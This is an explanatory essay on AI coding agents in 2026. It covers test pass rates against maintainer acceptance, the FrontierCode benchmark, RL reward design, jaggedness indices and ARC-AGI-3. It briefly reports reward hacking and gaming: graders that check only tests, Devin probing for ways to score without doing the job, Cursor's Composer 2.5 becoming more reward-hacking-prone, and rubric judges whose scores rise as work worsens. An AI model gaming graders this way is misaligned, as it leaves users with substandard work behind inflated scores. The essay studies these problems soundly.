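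The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, although the projects had merged all of them. Reviewers differ in taste, and some may have held an old change to a newer standard. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so an acceptance rate of 34% becomes 50%. All the human-written changes pass the tests, so the models' test pass rates need no correction.

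On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency. The results were similar when METR counted as accepted any change that a maintainer rated at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so small matters of taste cannot account for most of the gap.

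Some changes were rejected only for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or did not properly fix the issue. The benchmark's tests had therefore missed functional errors as well as poor style, so more thorough tests would close part of the gap.

The reasons for rejection also differed between models. Claude Opus 4's code was accepted only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its failures passed the tests and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models. Code quality can evidently improve from one model to the next, but strong test results do not guarantee it.

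If training on tests improved only what the tests measure, we might expect the gap between the pass rate and the acceptance rate to widen over time. METR found weak evidence of this. The pass rate on the tests rose 9.6 points per year faster than the adjusted acceptance rate (standard error 5.5). When METR kept only the models that were state of the art at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), which is indistinguishable from zero. In scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than the pass rate.

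METR's most important caveat is that each agent had one attempt and received no comments. Human developers usually revise a change after a reviewer criticises it, and the 47 human changes had already been through review, so the study compares agents' first drafts with people's finished work. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standard, and thinks that better prompts could fix many of the problems.

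The models are also old. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, and several generations have followed. The tasks were small, with human solutions changing about 17 lines on average, and METR used a single agent program for all the models.

OpenAI had already given up on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), the company said models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. METR had found only one such rejection in 27 issues, but its check covered just three projects. Leaked problems would inflate a model's score and faulty tests would lower it, so by then the score was hard to interpret even as a measure of working code.

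### A benchmark that grades like a maintainer

In June 2026, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released a benchmark whose grader is meant to reflect maintainers' judgement. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source developers wrote for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The agent gets a brief description of the task and the project's guidelines on testing and style, much as a new human contributor would.

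Each task comes with a list of criteria. Some are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse a change that failed one. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, it gets a weighted score for everything on the list, including the quality of its tests, its style and whether it touched code it should have left alone. Programs check some criteria by running tests, and others are graded against written rubrics.

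Each model makes five attempts at every level of reasoning effort, and Cognition reports the average score at the model's best level. Attempts that fail a blocker count as zero, so a model that cleared the blockers in two of five attempts, scoring 0.9 and 0.8, would get (0.9 + 0.8) / 5, or 34%. The share of attempts that clear all the blockers is therefore at least as high as the reported score.

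One task shows what such a grader can catch. According to SchrodingCatAI's *【Deep Dive】Frontier Code*, the agent had to write a function for printing warnings and then use it for every warning in a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each warning but left any further lines printing directly to the screen. The program's output was correct, but if a developer later changed the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each warning would go there.

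Making criteria like these fair takes a lot of work. Cognition has its authors test them against deliberately flawed solutions, and one of its researchers reviews every task by hand. According to The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026), Devin also looks for new ways to score well without doing the job properly. The article objects that these checks make the judgement more consistent but not objective, because a group of maintainers and Cognition's researchers still decides what good code is.

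Scores on the 100 hardest tasks rose about 20 points between June and October, but roughly 12 of those points came from a change in the benchmark's version. Claude Opus 4.8 led in June with 34.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% by October on the newer version, 1.1, which seems to be more lenient. Opus 4.8 scored 46.5% on that version.

### Stricter standards in version 2.0

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, set a higher standard than version 1.1. Its tasks come from 55% more projects and have 43% more blockers, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. It also puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the instructions do not state but that a careful programmer would infer from them and from the code.

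One of the benchmark's thoroughness criteria applies when a user reports a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in a closely related part. To meet this criterion, the agent must find and fix both. A solution that fixes only the reported bug does what the user literally asked and would pass a test written for that case.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
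| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% |

The range across these six models grew from about 11 points on version 1.1 to nearly 28 on version 2.0, because Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra lost around ten points each and the others lost more than twenty. Models that looked similar under the looser standard evidently differed a lot in how well they handled larger changes and unstated requirements. Anthropic has since reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched*, so even the best models still fall well short of what the maintainers asked for.

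The maintainers' standards are strict, however. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviews kept finding overlooked cases in the originals. Some human-written changes that projects accepted would probably lose points too, so a score of 49% does not mean that maintainers would reject half of a model's work in practice.

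Cognition also sells coding models and enters them in its own benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* takes its results from Cognition's leaderboard, so it is not an independent check. It adds that models run in different agent programs, such as Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Devin for Cognition's, so the scores reflect the program as well as the model.

### What more RL did to Kimi K3

Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) confirms that the company made SWE-2 by applying RL to Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Comparing the two models therefore allows a closer look at the effect of training. K3 had already undergone extensive RL on coding tasks. For SWE-2, Cognition used three times as many training environments as for its previous model, and used early versions of SWE-2 to help find and close gaps in the graders.

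| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 44.2% | 50.0% | 5.8 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 17.7% | 23.9% | 6.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 5.8 |

SWE-2's gains over K3 are almost the same on both versions of FrontierCode. Cognition released version 2.0 after the model, so if SWE-2 had only learned to satisfy the kind of criteria in version 1.1, its advantage should have shrunk on the newer version. The training seems to have improved something that both versions measure.

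SWE-2's gain on FrontierCode may not reflect better code quality in particular. The model gained about as much on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on tasks whose instructions spell out in detail what a program will check. A model that gets more of its changes to work will clear more of FrontierCode's blockers even if its style stays the same.

SWE-2 also inherited K3's weakness under the stricter standard. It was 4.6 points behind Opus 5.5 on version 1.1 but 21.6 points behind on version 2.0. K3's score fell by nearly the same amount as SWE-2's between the versions, so Cognition's RL did not cause the weakness but did little to fix it.

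In late November, less than three months after SWE-2, Cognition released a second model trained from K3 by RL. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reports a score of 41.3% on FrontierCode 2.0, about 70% higher than SWE-2's 24.1% in the same set of results. This gain casts doubt on the conclusion one might have drawn from the earlier results alone, that RL can make a coding model somewhat more capable without teaching it to be thorough.

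Cognition attributes much of the improvement to a wider range of tasks, from science and performance engineering to cybersecurity, and says it aimed at general intelligence and long pieces of work. If so, broad training improved a skill that is hard to grade. But the company also added longer tasks and changed its training algorithm to keep training stable for much longer. Without a run that changed only the range of tasks, we can't tell how much the breadth contributed.

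Cognition may also have trained directly for code quality. When the company released an earlier model, Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) wrote in *SWE-1.7* that it applied the same principles of good software engineering in FrontierCode and in its training. That model scored 12.2 points higher than its starting point, Kimi K2.7, on FrontierCode 1.1, but only 4.3 points higher on a multilingual version of SWE-bench. K2.7 already scored 73.5% on the SWE-bench version, so it had less room to improve there, but we would also expect training that rewards mergeability to produce a larger gain on it.

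### Rewards that ignore quality

One proposed cause of this cleanup is that developers train models with graders that check only whether code works. Code that is hard to maintain then earns the same reward as clean code, as the slow Fibonacci function did. In 2025, METR similarly suggested that models trained on automatic scores might do better at tasks that can be scored automatically.

The reward can even favour the less thorough solution. Cognition trained SWE-2 with

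R = S − λC

where S is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise, C is the cost of the attempt, and λ sets how heavily cost counts at a given level of reasoning effort. Suppose one attempt fixes the bug that the user reported and costs 1 unit. Another also looks for the same bug elsewhere and costs 1.5 units. If the grader checks only the reported bug, both succeed, and with λ = 0.1 their rewards are 0.90 and 0.85. Training would then push the model towards stopping early. A grader that also tested the second place would reverse this, because the first attempt's reward would fall to −0.10. Much therefore depends on how thorough the grader is.

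Developers have seen RL change aspects of a model's work that their graders did not score. Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* that their model had begun to overthink and check its work excessively. The next model, SWE-1.7, explored so much before editing that users complained. SWE-2 at its medium setting took a median of 18 steps to start editing, compared with 48 for SWE-1.7. The cost term in the reward probably contributed to this reduction, but SWE-2 also started from a stronger model, and Cognition attributes much of the improvement to better judgement about which code matters.

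Cognition's November results also suggest that mergeable code is partly a separate skill from code that works.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | SWE-Atlas QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 | 59.7 | 19.9 | 70.2 |
| SWE-2.1 | 50.0 | 41.3 | 71.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 61.5 | 43.8 | 61.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.8 | 47.3 | 77.4 |

Kimi K3.1, a successor to K3, beat SWE-2.1 by almost ten points on Terminal-Bench but scored less than half as high on FrontierCode. It nearly matched GPT-6.2 Sol on Terminal-Bench but was far behind it on FrontierCode. General ability alone cannot explain this pattern, so the models' training or the agent programs they ran in must also matter. Opus 5.5 scored 47.3 here and 45.5 in October, which suggests how much results vary between sets of runs. The differences between K3.1 and the other models are far larger.

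None of this proves that test-based graders cause poor code. The human-written code that models learn from during text prediction is often poor too, so a model may have written poor code before any RL. METR and Cognition compared finished models, so their results can't separate the grader's effect from that of earlier training. A developer could do this by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, scoring one on tests alone and the other on tests and quality, and having maintainers review the code without knowing which copy wrote it.

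### Vague requests and missing feedback

A rival explanation is that agents produce unmergeable code because nobody has told them what the maintainers want. Cognition says that models have become very good at following long, careful specifications but struggle to infer what the user intended or what a project's conventions require. On this view, a coding model can write a clean change and would do so if asked.

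METR's first comparison is some evidence against this. METR checked all 18 tasks and judged that none required private knowledge, since the projects are well documented and their developers discuss everything in public. The agent broke rules on documentation and formatting that it could have read. FrontierCode's tasks also come with the project's guidelines. In both cases, the agent had to look for some of the requirements itself, but a person would have to do the same.

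The table above also provides weak evidence that Kimi K3.1's trouble with mergeable code doesn't come from a general inability to handle vague requests. SWE-Atlas QA tests whether a model can answer difficult questions about how a large program works, and Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* explains that these questions are deliberately underspecified. K3.1 and SWE-2.1 did almost equally well on it, although SWE-2.1 scored twice as high on FrontierCode. The evidence is weak because answering a question is a different task from deciding how far a change should extend.

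Training with narrow graders may also make models worse at handling vague requests. If every training task states exactly what the grader will check, the model never has to infer an unstated requirement, so RL can't reinforce that skill. Yann Dubois of OpenAI made the same point about consultants, whose clients rarely supply a complete problem. If so, more detailed prompts would help users today, and training on less complete prompts might reduce the need for that detail.

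The other competing explanation is that the agents get no feedback. A reviewer could point out many of the defects METR listed, such as missing documentation, in one comment. Each FrontierCode attempt is also a single submission with no reply from a reviewer. If agents responded to review as well as people do, a low acceptance rate for first drafts would matter much less, and the remaining drawback would be the time reviewers spend.

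METR's studies and FrontierCode don't measure how well agents revise their code after review, because neither sends comments back to the agent. Ilya Sutskever's story of a model that reintroduced one bug while fixing another suggests that a second round may not always help, but he was describing 2025 models. A better test would give an agent the maintainer's comments, let it revise, and record how many rounds and how many minutes of human attention it needed to produce an acceptable change. METR has proposed comparing the total time that people and agents need to finish a change.

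K3.1 and SWE-2.1 both worked without feedback and from the same vague requests, so neither factor explains why the two models differ so much. Differences in training explain this better. Missing feedback and vague requests do explain why a first draft needs work, and they help explain why even the best model loses about half the points.

### Scoring quality during training

If the graders are at fault, developers could also score code quality. *Agentic Rubrics* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader that runs no tests. One agent explores the project and writes a checklist for the task, with items such as which files a good change should touch and which existing functions it should respect. A separate model then scores each proposed change against the checklist.

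The scores agreed well with the tests. Given one change that passed and one that failed, the grader rated the passing one higher about 89% of the time. When it chose the best of 16 attempts by a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, the chosen changes solved 54.2% of SWE-bench Verified, at least 3.5 points more than with other selection methods. The grader also found faults that the tests had missed. But the researchers measured its success mainly by the same tests, so the selection result is weak evidence of whether maintainers would have preferred its choices.

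Using such a grader as a reward is riskier than using it to choose among finished answers, because training reinforces whatever raises the score. Scale Labs reported in September 2026 that in RL with rubrics, the model acting as judge can keep giving higher scores while the work gets worse. Scale Labs says its remedy, rubric dropout, reduces the problem with almost no overhead. The remedy is named after dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training.

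Cursor, which also makes a coding agent, trained its Composer 2.5 model with more specific feedback than a single score for each attempt. It inserted a short written hint at the point in an attempt where the model could have done better, such as a list of the available tools after the model had tried to use one that did not exist. It then trained the model towards the answers it gave with the hint in view. Cursor used this method partly to improve the model's behaviour and communication. But The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that the company also trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before, and that the model became more prone to reward hacking as a result.

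Developers can reward more than passing tests, and SWE-2.1's rise suggests that further training can greatly improve mergeability. But each quality they add to the reward needs a grader that stays reliable over thousands of training steps, and such a grader is harder to build for readability than for a function's output.

### Output at work

Studies of working programmers give mixed evidence on how much the remaining defects matter. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. If AI had been adding many serious errors, the company would probably have reversed a larger share.

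Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not keep pace with coding activity either.

The two results are compatible. Companies reverse a change when it does visible harm, but seldom because it duplicates a function or is hard to read. Reviewers may also have corrected the worst code before merging it, in which case the extra work would appear as review time. Such cleanup could be one reason releases grew so much less than coding activity. But a team also has to decide what to build, test it with users and persuade people to adopt it, and those steps would hold back releases even if all the AI's code could be merged without cleanup.

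## How uneven frontier models are in late 2026

Working code that a maintainer would reject is one example of a wider unevenness, which is hard to quantify because the result depends on which tasks and people one chooses.

### Where the term comes from

On July 25, 2024, Andrej Karpathy posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" to describe how models could solve complex mathematics problems and still fail very simple ones, such as whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reproduces the exchange that followed. Ethan Mollick replied within minutes that a paper he had co-written in 2023 already described a "jagged technological frontier", and Karpathy admitted he might have come across it. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, also traces the word to Mollick's study and credits Karpathy with helping to popularise it.

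Karpathy was describing models from before o1, and Morris and colleagues mention even older cases. GPT-3 did well at complex language tasks but was unreliable at simple arithmetic, and Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers need far less computation for high-level reasoning than for basic perception. RL on gradable tasks therefore can't be the only cause of jaggedness, though it may have changed which tasks models do best.

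### Turning it into a number

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, compare a model with people on each task i:

zᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ))

Here xᵢ is the model's score, μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of people's scores, and C is a cap, for instance 3. The list of these values is the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index J is their standard deviation across N tasks, where z̄ is their mean:

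J = √[(1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)²]

The paper gives an example with two Gemini models and two tests, AIME 2025 and the visual puzzle set ARC-AGI-1. The values of z are in brackets.

| | People's mean | Standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, problems solved out of 15 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (+1.99) | 14.25 (+2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1, percentage solved | 64.2 | 22.8 | 41 (−1.02) | 75 (+0.47) |
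| Jaggedness index J | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tests, J is half the distance between the two z values. The newer model is stronger and smoother because it improved much more on the puzzles than in mathematics, where the older model was already good.

Such examples go out of date quickly, as the same calculation for a current model shows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of the model, reports 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which gives a z of +1.50. Even with a perfect AIME score (+2.50), the model's J would be only 0.50. A model with full marks on both tests would have nearly the same J, 0.47, because a perfect score is more standard deviations above the human average on AIME than on ARC-AGI-1. These two tests can therefore no longer detect whatever unevenness remains.

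### Which people and which tasks

Morris and colleagues describe the AIME average as an expert average but the ARC-AGI-1 average only as a human one. Most adults would solve few or no AIME problems. Compared with them, both Gemini models would probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, which would raise J to 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.27 for Gemini 3 Pro. J would then depend on the cap too. With a cap of 2.3, which corresponds to the top 1% of people and which the paper also mentions, J for Gemini 2.5 Pro would be 1.66 instead of 2.01.

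The choice of tasks matters just as much. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Pro scores +1.99 on each of a benchmark collection's nine mathematics tests and −1.02 on its one puzzle test. The model's J falls from 1.50 to 0.90, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's in the original example. A list that favours the subjects developers train on most tends to make models look more even than they are.

Morris and colleagues suggest three ways to choose the list. The first uses the broad abilities that psychologists study, such as memory and reasoning, and has only ten to twenty categories. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) develops a framework of this kind. However, a high score on a memory test may be a poor guide to how useful a model is at work. The second uses practical skills, which are easier to interpret but far more numerous; one European catalogue lists about 14,000. The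 third is based on what people use models for, which changes as the models change.

Task lists also affect which model ranks first. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led that index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. On another combined index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, OpenAI reports 61.2 for GPT-6 Astra, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 60.9 and well below Fable 5.1's 65.7.

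### Current peaks and troughs

No published jaggedness index covers enough tasks to summarise a current model, but one model's results on different tests show roughly how uneven it is. The first three rows below come from OpenAI's announcement, and the last comes from *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a later model.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
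|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems with known answers | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer hard questions from many fields | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| AutomationBench | Carry out business workflows | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| Remote Labor Index | Complete paid freelance projects | 20.8% | 17.9% |

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reported that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved the last of the Tier 4 problems that no AI had solved before.

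Raw percentages are a poor guide to how a model compares with people. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none. A score of 3% does not show a weakness relative to people here, because no person had solved any of these problems.

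In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% on the same index for Claude Fable 5.2, so the professional's work was still better in almost 59% of projects. But this weakness is shrinking quickly. Fable 5.2's score is more than twice Fable 5.1's and about sixteen times the best score of a year earlier.

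Judging research is a more persistent weakness. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), a model reads two proposals for AI safety research and picks the better one. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and the 60% is even weaker evidence of skill because it is the best of several models' scores. In Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

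With so few pairs, a score slightly below chance doesn't show that the newer model has got worse. The experts' labels may also be wrong, since they are judgements about research rather than facts a program can look up. Still, models that solve almost all of Tier 4 seem to have improved little at telling a promising proposal from a weaker one.

Models also differ in whether they admit that they don't know something. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, measures this with

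guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either gets wrong or declines, so it doesn't measure how much the model knows. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 24 wrong and declines 16 has a rate of 60%. A model that gets 90 right, gets 6 wrong and declines 4 has the same rate, although it makes a quarter as many errors.

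*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. This wide range among strong models suggests that guessing depends heavily on how a developer trains its model.

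A simple grader could encourage guessing. If a correct answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, a guess can raise the score but never lower it. If a wrong answer instead loses 1 point and declining scores 0, a guess with probability p of being right scores 2p − 1 on average, so it beats declining only when p is above one half. OpenAI has not published the graders it used, so we don't know whether this explains its rate.

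### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a question about a car wash became the best-known example of jaggedness. Models were asked whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash fifty metres away. Some recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. *Jagged Intelligence*, a page of online notes, contrasts this mistake with a model's ability to reorganise a 100,000-line program, and says that Karpathy often repeats the example. It adds that people often can't tell the task a model fails from the one it has just done well.

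A likely explanation is that the question resembles a more common one, whether a short trip is worth driving, and the usual advice there is to walk. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs reasoning benchmarks, found similar errors in 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at unfamiliar puzzle games. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the models often mistook a new game for a familiar one such as Tetris. GPT-5.5 treated one puzzle as the ball-and-paddle game Breakout and wasted its moves by following the wrong rules.

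The car-wash failures don't show whether the models of December 2026 have the same weakness, because those models are several versions newer. A correct answer from one of them wouldn't show that the weakness is gone, because people have discussed the question so widely that its answer is probably in the training data. A fairer test would use many new questions of the same type, such as whether to cycle or take the bus to a bicycle repair shop, and count how often each model's answer fails to account for the object that has to be brought along.

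### Scores that rise together

Although a model's skills are uneven, they seem to be related, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between benchmarks, which are 1 when two benchmarks put models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

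The wide range of model release dates inflates these correlations. One of the benchmarks has results for models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any two tests would rank models so far apart in age in the same order, even if the tests measured unrelated skills. The correlations are also based on few models, since Epoch required only five in common for each pair of benchmarks.

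Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after the release of Gemini 3, tries to explain the correlations between benchmark scores. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what remains. The first sum captured about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, at 0.30 for graduate-level science questions, 0.28 for practice AIME problems and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified. A model that did well on one of these tests usually did well on the others.

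The second sum gave positive weights to tests of agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and to FrontierMath Tier 4. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, which explains the title, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. This pattern barely stood out from random noise, but it fits Anthropic's known focus on coding agents. Epoch also had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

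A similar difference appeared in September 2026. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 on mathematics benchmarks but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. Epoch AI scales its index to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so GPT-6 Astra's six-point gap between subjects is noticeable but small compared with the progress between generations. This comparison is only approximate because, as *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out, the size of a step on such an index depends on the assumptions of the statistical model.

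Successive models from one company don't improve evenly either. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on three coding tests. Astra scored 19 points higher on Terminal-Bench and 8 points higher on questions about how large programs work, but 4 points lower on DeepSWE.

### ARC-AGI-3, from March to November

ARC-AGI-3, another benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, is the most dramatic example of a weakness that disappeared. It puts a model in a simple game without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that when the benchmark came out in March 2026, people with no preparation had solved all 135 environments, while every frontier model scored below 1%.

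The scoring is stricter than a count of levels solved. For each level a model completes, it earns

score = min(1, (human actions / model actions)²)

The human reference is the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs twice as many actions as the reference scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. A model that completed every level with about 26% more actions would score 63%, so a middling score can come from using extra actions as well as from failing levels.

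| Time in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The last two rows come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a report on the foundation's annual results. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard setup carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep, while the adapted setup also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. With the standard setup, the model may have to work out the same things again.

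It is debatable which score is fairer. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes François Chollet, the foundation's co-founder, as accepting general-purpose settings that every customer can use, but not software built for the benchmark. An early test gives this distinction some support. With hand-made software, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar environment and 0% on an unfamiliar one. OpenAI's adapted setup works across all the games, so it seems to help the model use an ability it already has. A weak spot in a model's abilities may therefore be partly due to the software around it.

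In September, GPT-6 Astra performed well above human level, using fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Frontier models had scored close to zero on the same task six months earlier. But the foundation does not treat the result as proof of general intelligence. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the foundation objects that the puzzles are closed and deterministic, unlike most situations outside a test.

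### How one factor can coexist with large gaps

The correlations compare models with one another, so they don't measure jaggedness, which compares a model's abilities with people's. Suppose three models have the following results, in standard deviations from the human average.

| | Mathematics | Freelance projects | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest model | +1 | −2 | 1.5 |
| Middle model | +2 | −1 | 1.5 |
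| Newest model | +3 | 0 | 1.5 |

The two columns rise by the same amounts, so their correlation is exactly 1 and one component explains all the variation. Yet every model is three standard deviations better at mathematics than at freelance work, and J does not change. Principal component analysis first subtracts each benchmark's average, which in this example removes the whole gap between the two tasks.

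The real results have some of this structure. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 come from different companies, but both do best on Tier 4 and worst on the Remote Labor Index. If every developer concentrates its RL on mathematics and code, all of their models will become especially strong in those areas, and comparing the models with each other will mostly fail to reveal this unevenness.

### Why correlation does not identify the cause

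Epoch AI's article contrasts two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate, but developers work on each because customers want them all. Scores would rise together in either world. The article treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's heavy investment in coding agents had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

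RL could produce the common factor either by strengthening a shared ability or by training many separate ones at once. Larger base models, better training text or more computation could also produce it, and these tend to arrive in the same release. The gaps relative to people are just as ambiguous. Models may do well at mathematics relative to people because its answers are easy to grade, because so much worked mathematics is available to imitate, or because people are not especially good at it.

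Epoch suggests testing models on unusual tasks that developers have not trained for, to check whether the scores still follow the common factor. But outsiders don't know what would count as unusual. ARC-AGI-3 was meant to be such a test, but its format was public by the time Anthropic developed Opus 5. The Decoder notes in *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* that Anthropic could have used RL on similar puzzles, though nothing shows that it did.

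Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzles, Witness, offers a partial check. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, level with Fable 5, although it was well ahead of Anthropic's Fable models on ARC-AGI-3. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was also much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game with a less familiar combination of rules. Ning thought this was consistent with training on a particular genre of puzzle. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation replied that one bad game could be an isolated setback, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games.

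Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. He expects developers to approach interactive puzzles as they did coding, concentrating on the most prominent benchmark before moving on to harder and more varied ones. Scores on many puzzle benchmarks would then eventually rise together, even if each new kind of puzzle had needed its own training.

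## What success in mathematics implies for other work

In 2026, AI systems began solving famous open problems in mathematics. Developers can train a model on puzzles like those in a benchmark, but these problems had no known solutions to train on, so solving them showed that the systems could go beyond the answers in their training data. People then argued about whether similar progress would follow in law, sales or video editing. The most optimistic view was that AI would first speed up AI research, which would then lead to progress in these other fields.

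### Three open problems and a proof checker

In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. For example, the four corners of two unit equilateral triangles that share a side form five such pairs. As Kucharski explains in *Solving maths won't solve intelligence* (2026), Erdős thought that even the best arrangement would have only slightly more than n pairs, but the model showed that far more are possible.

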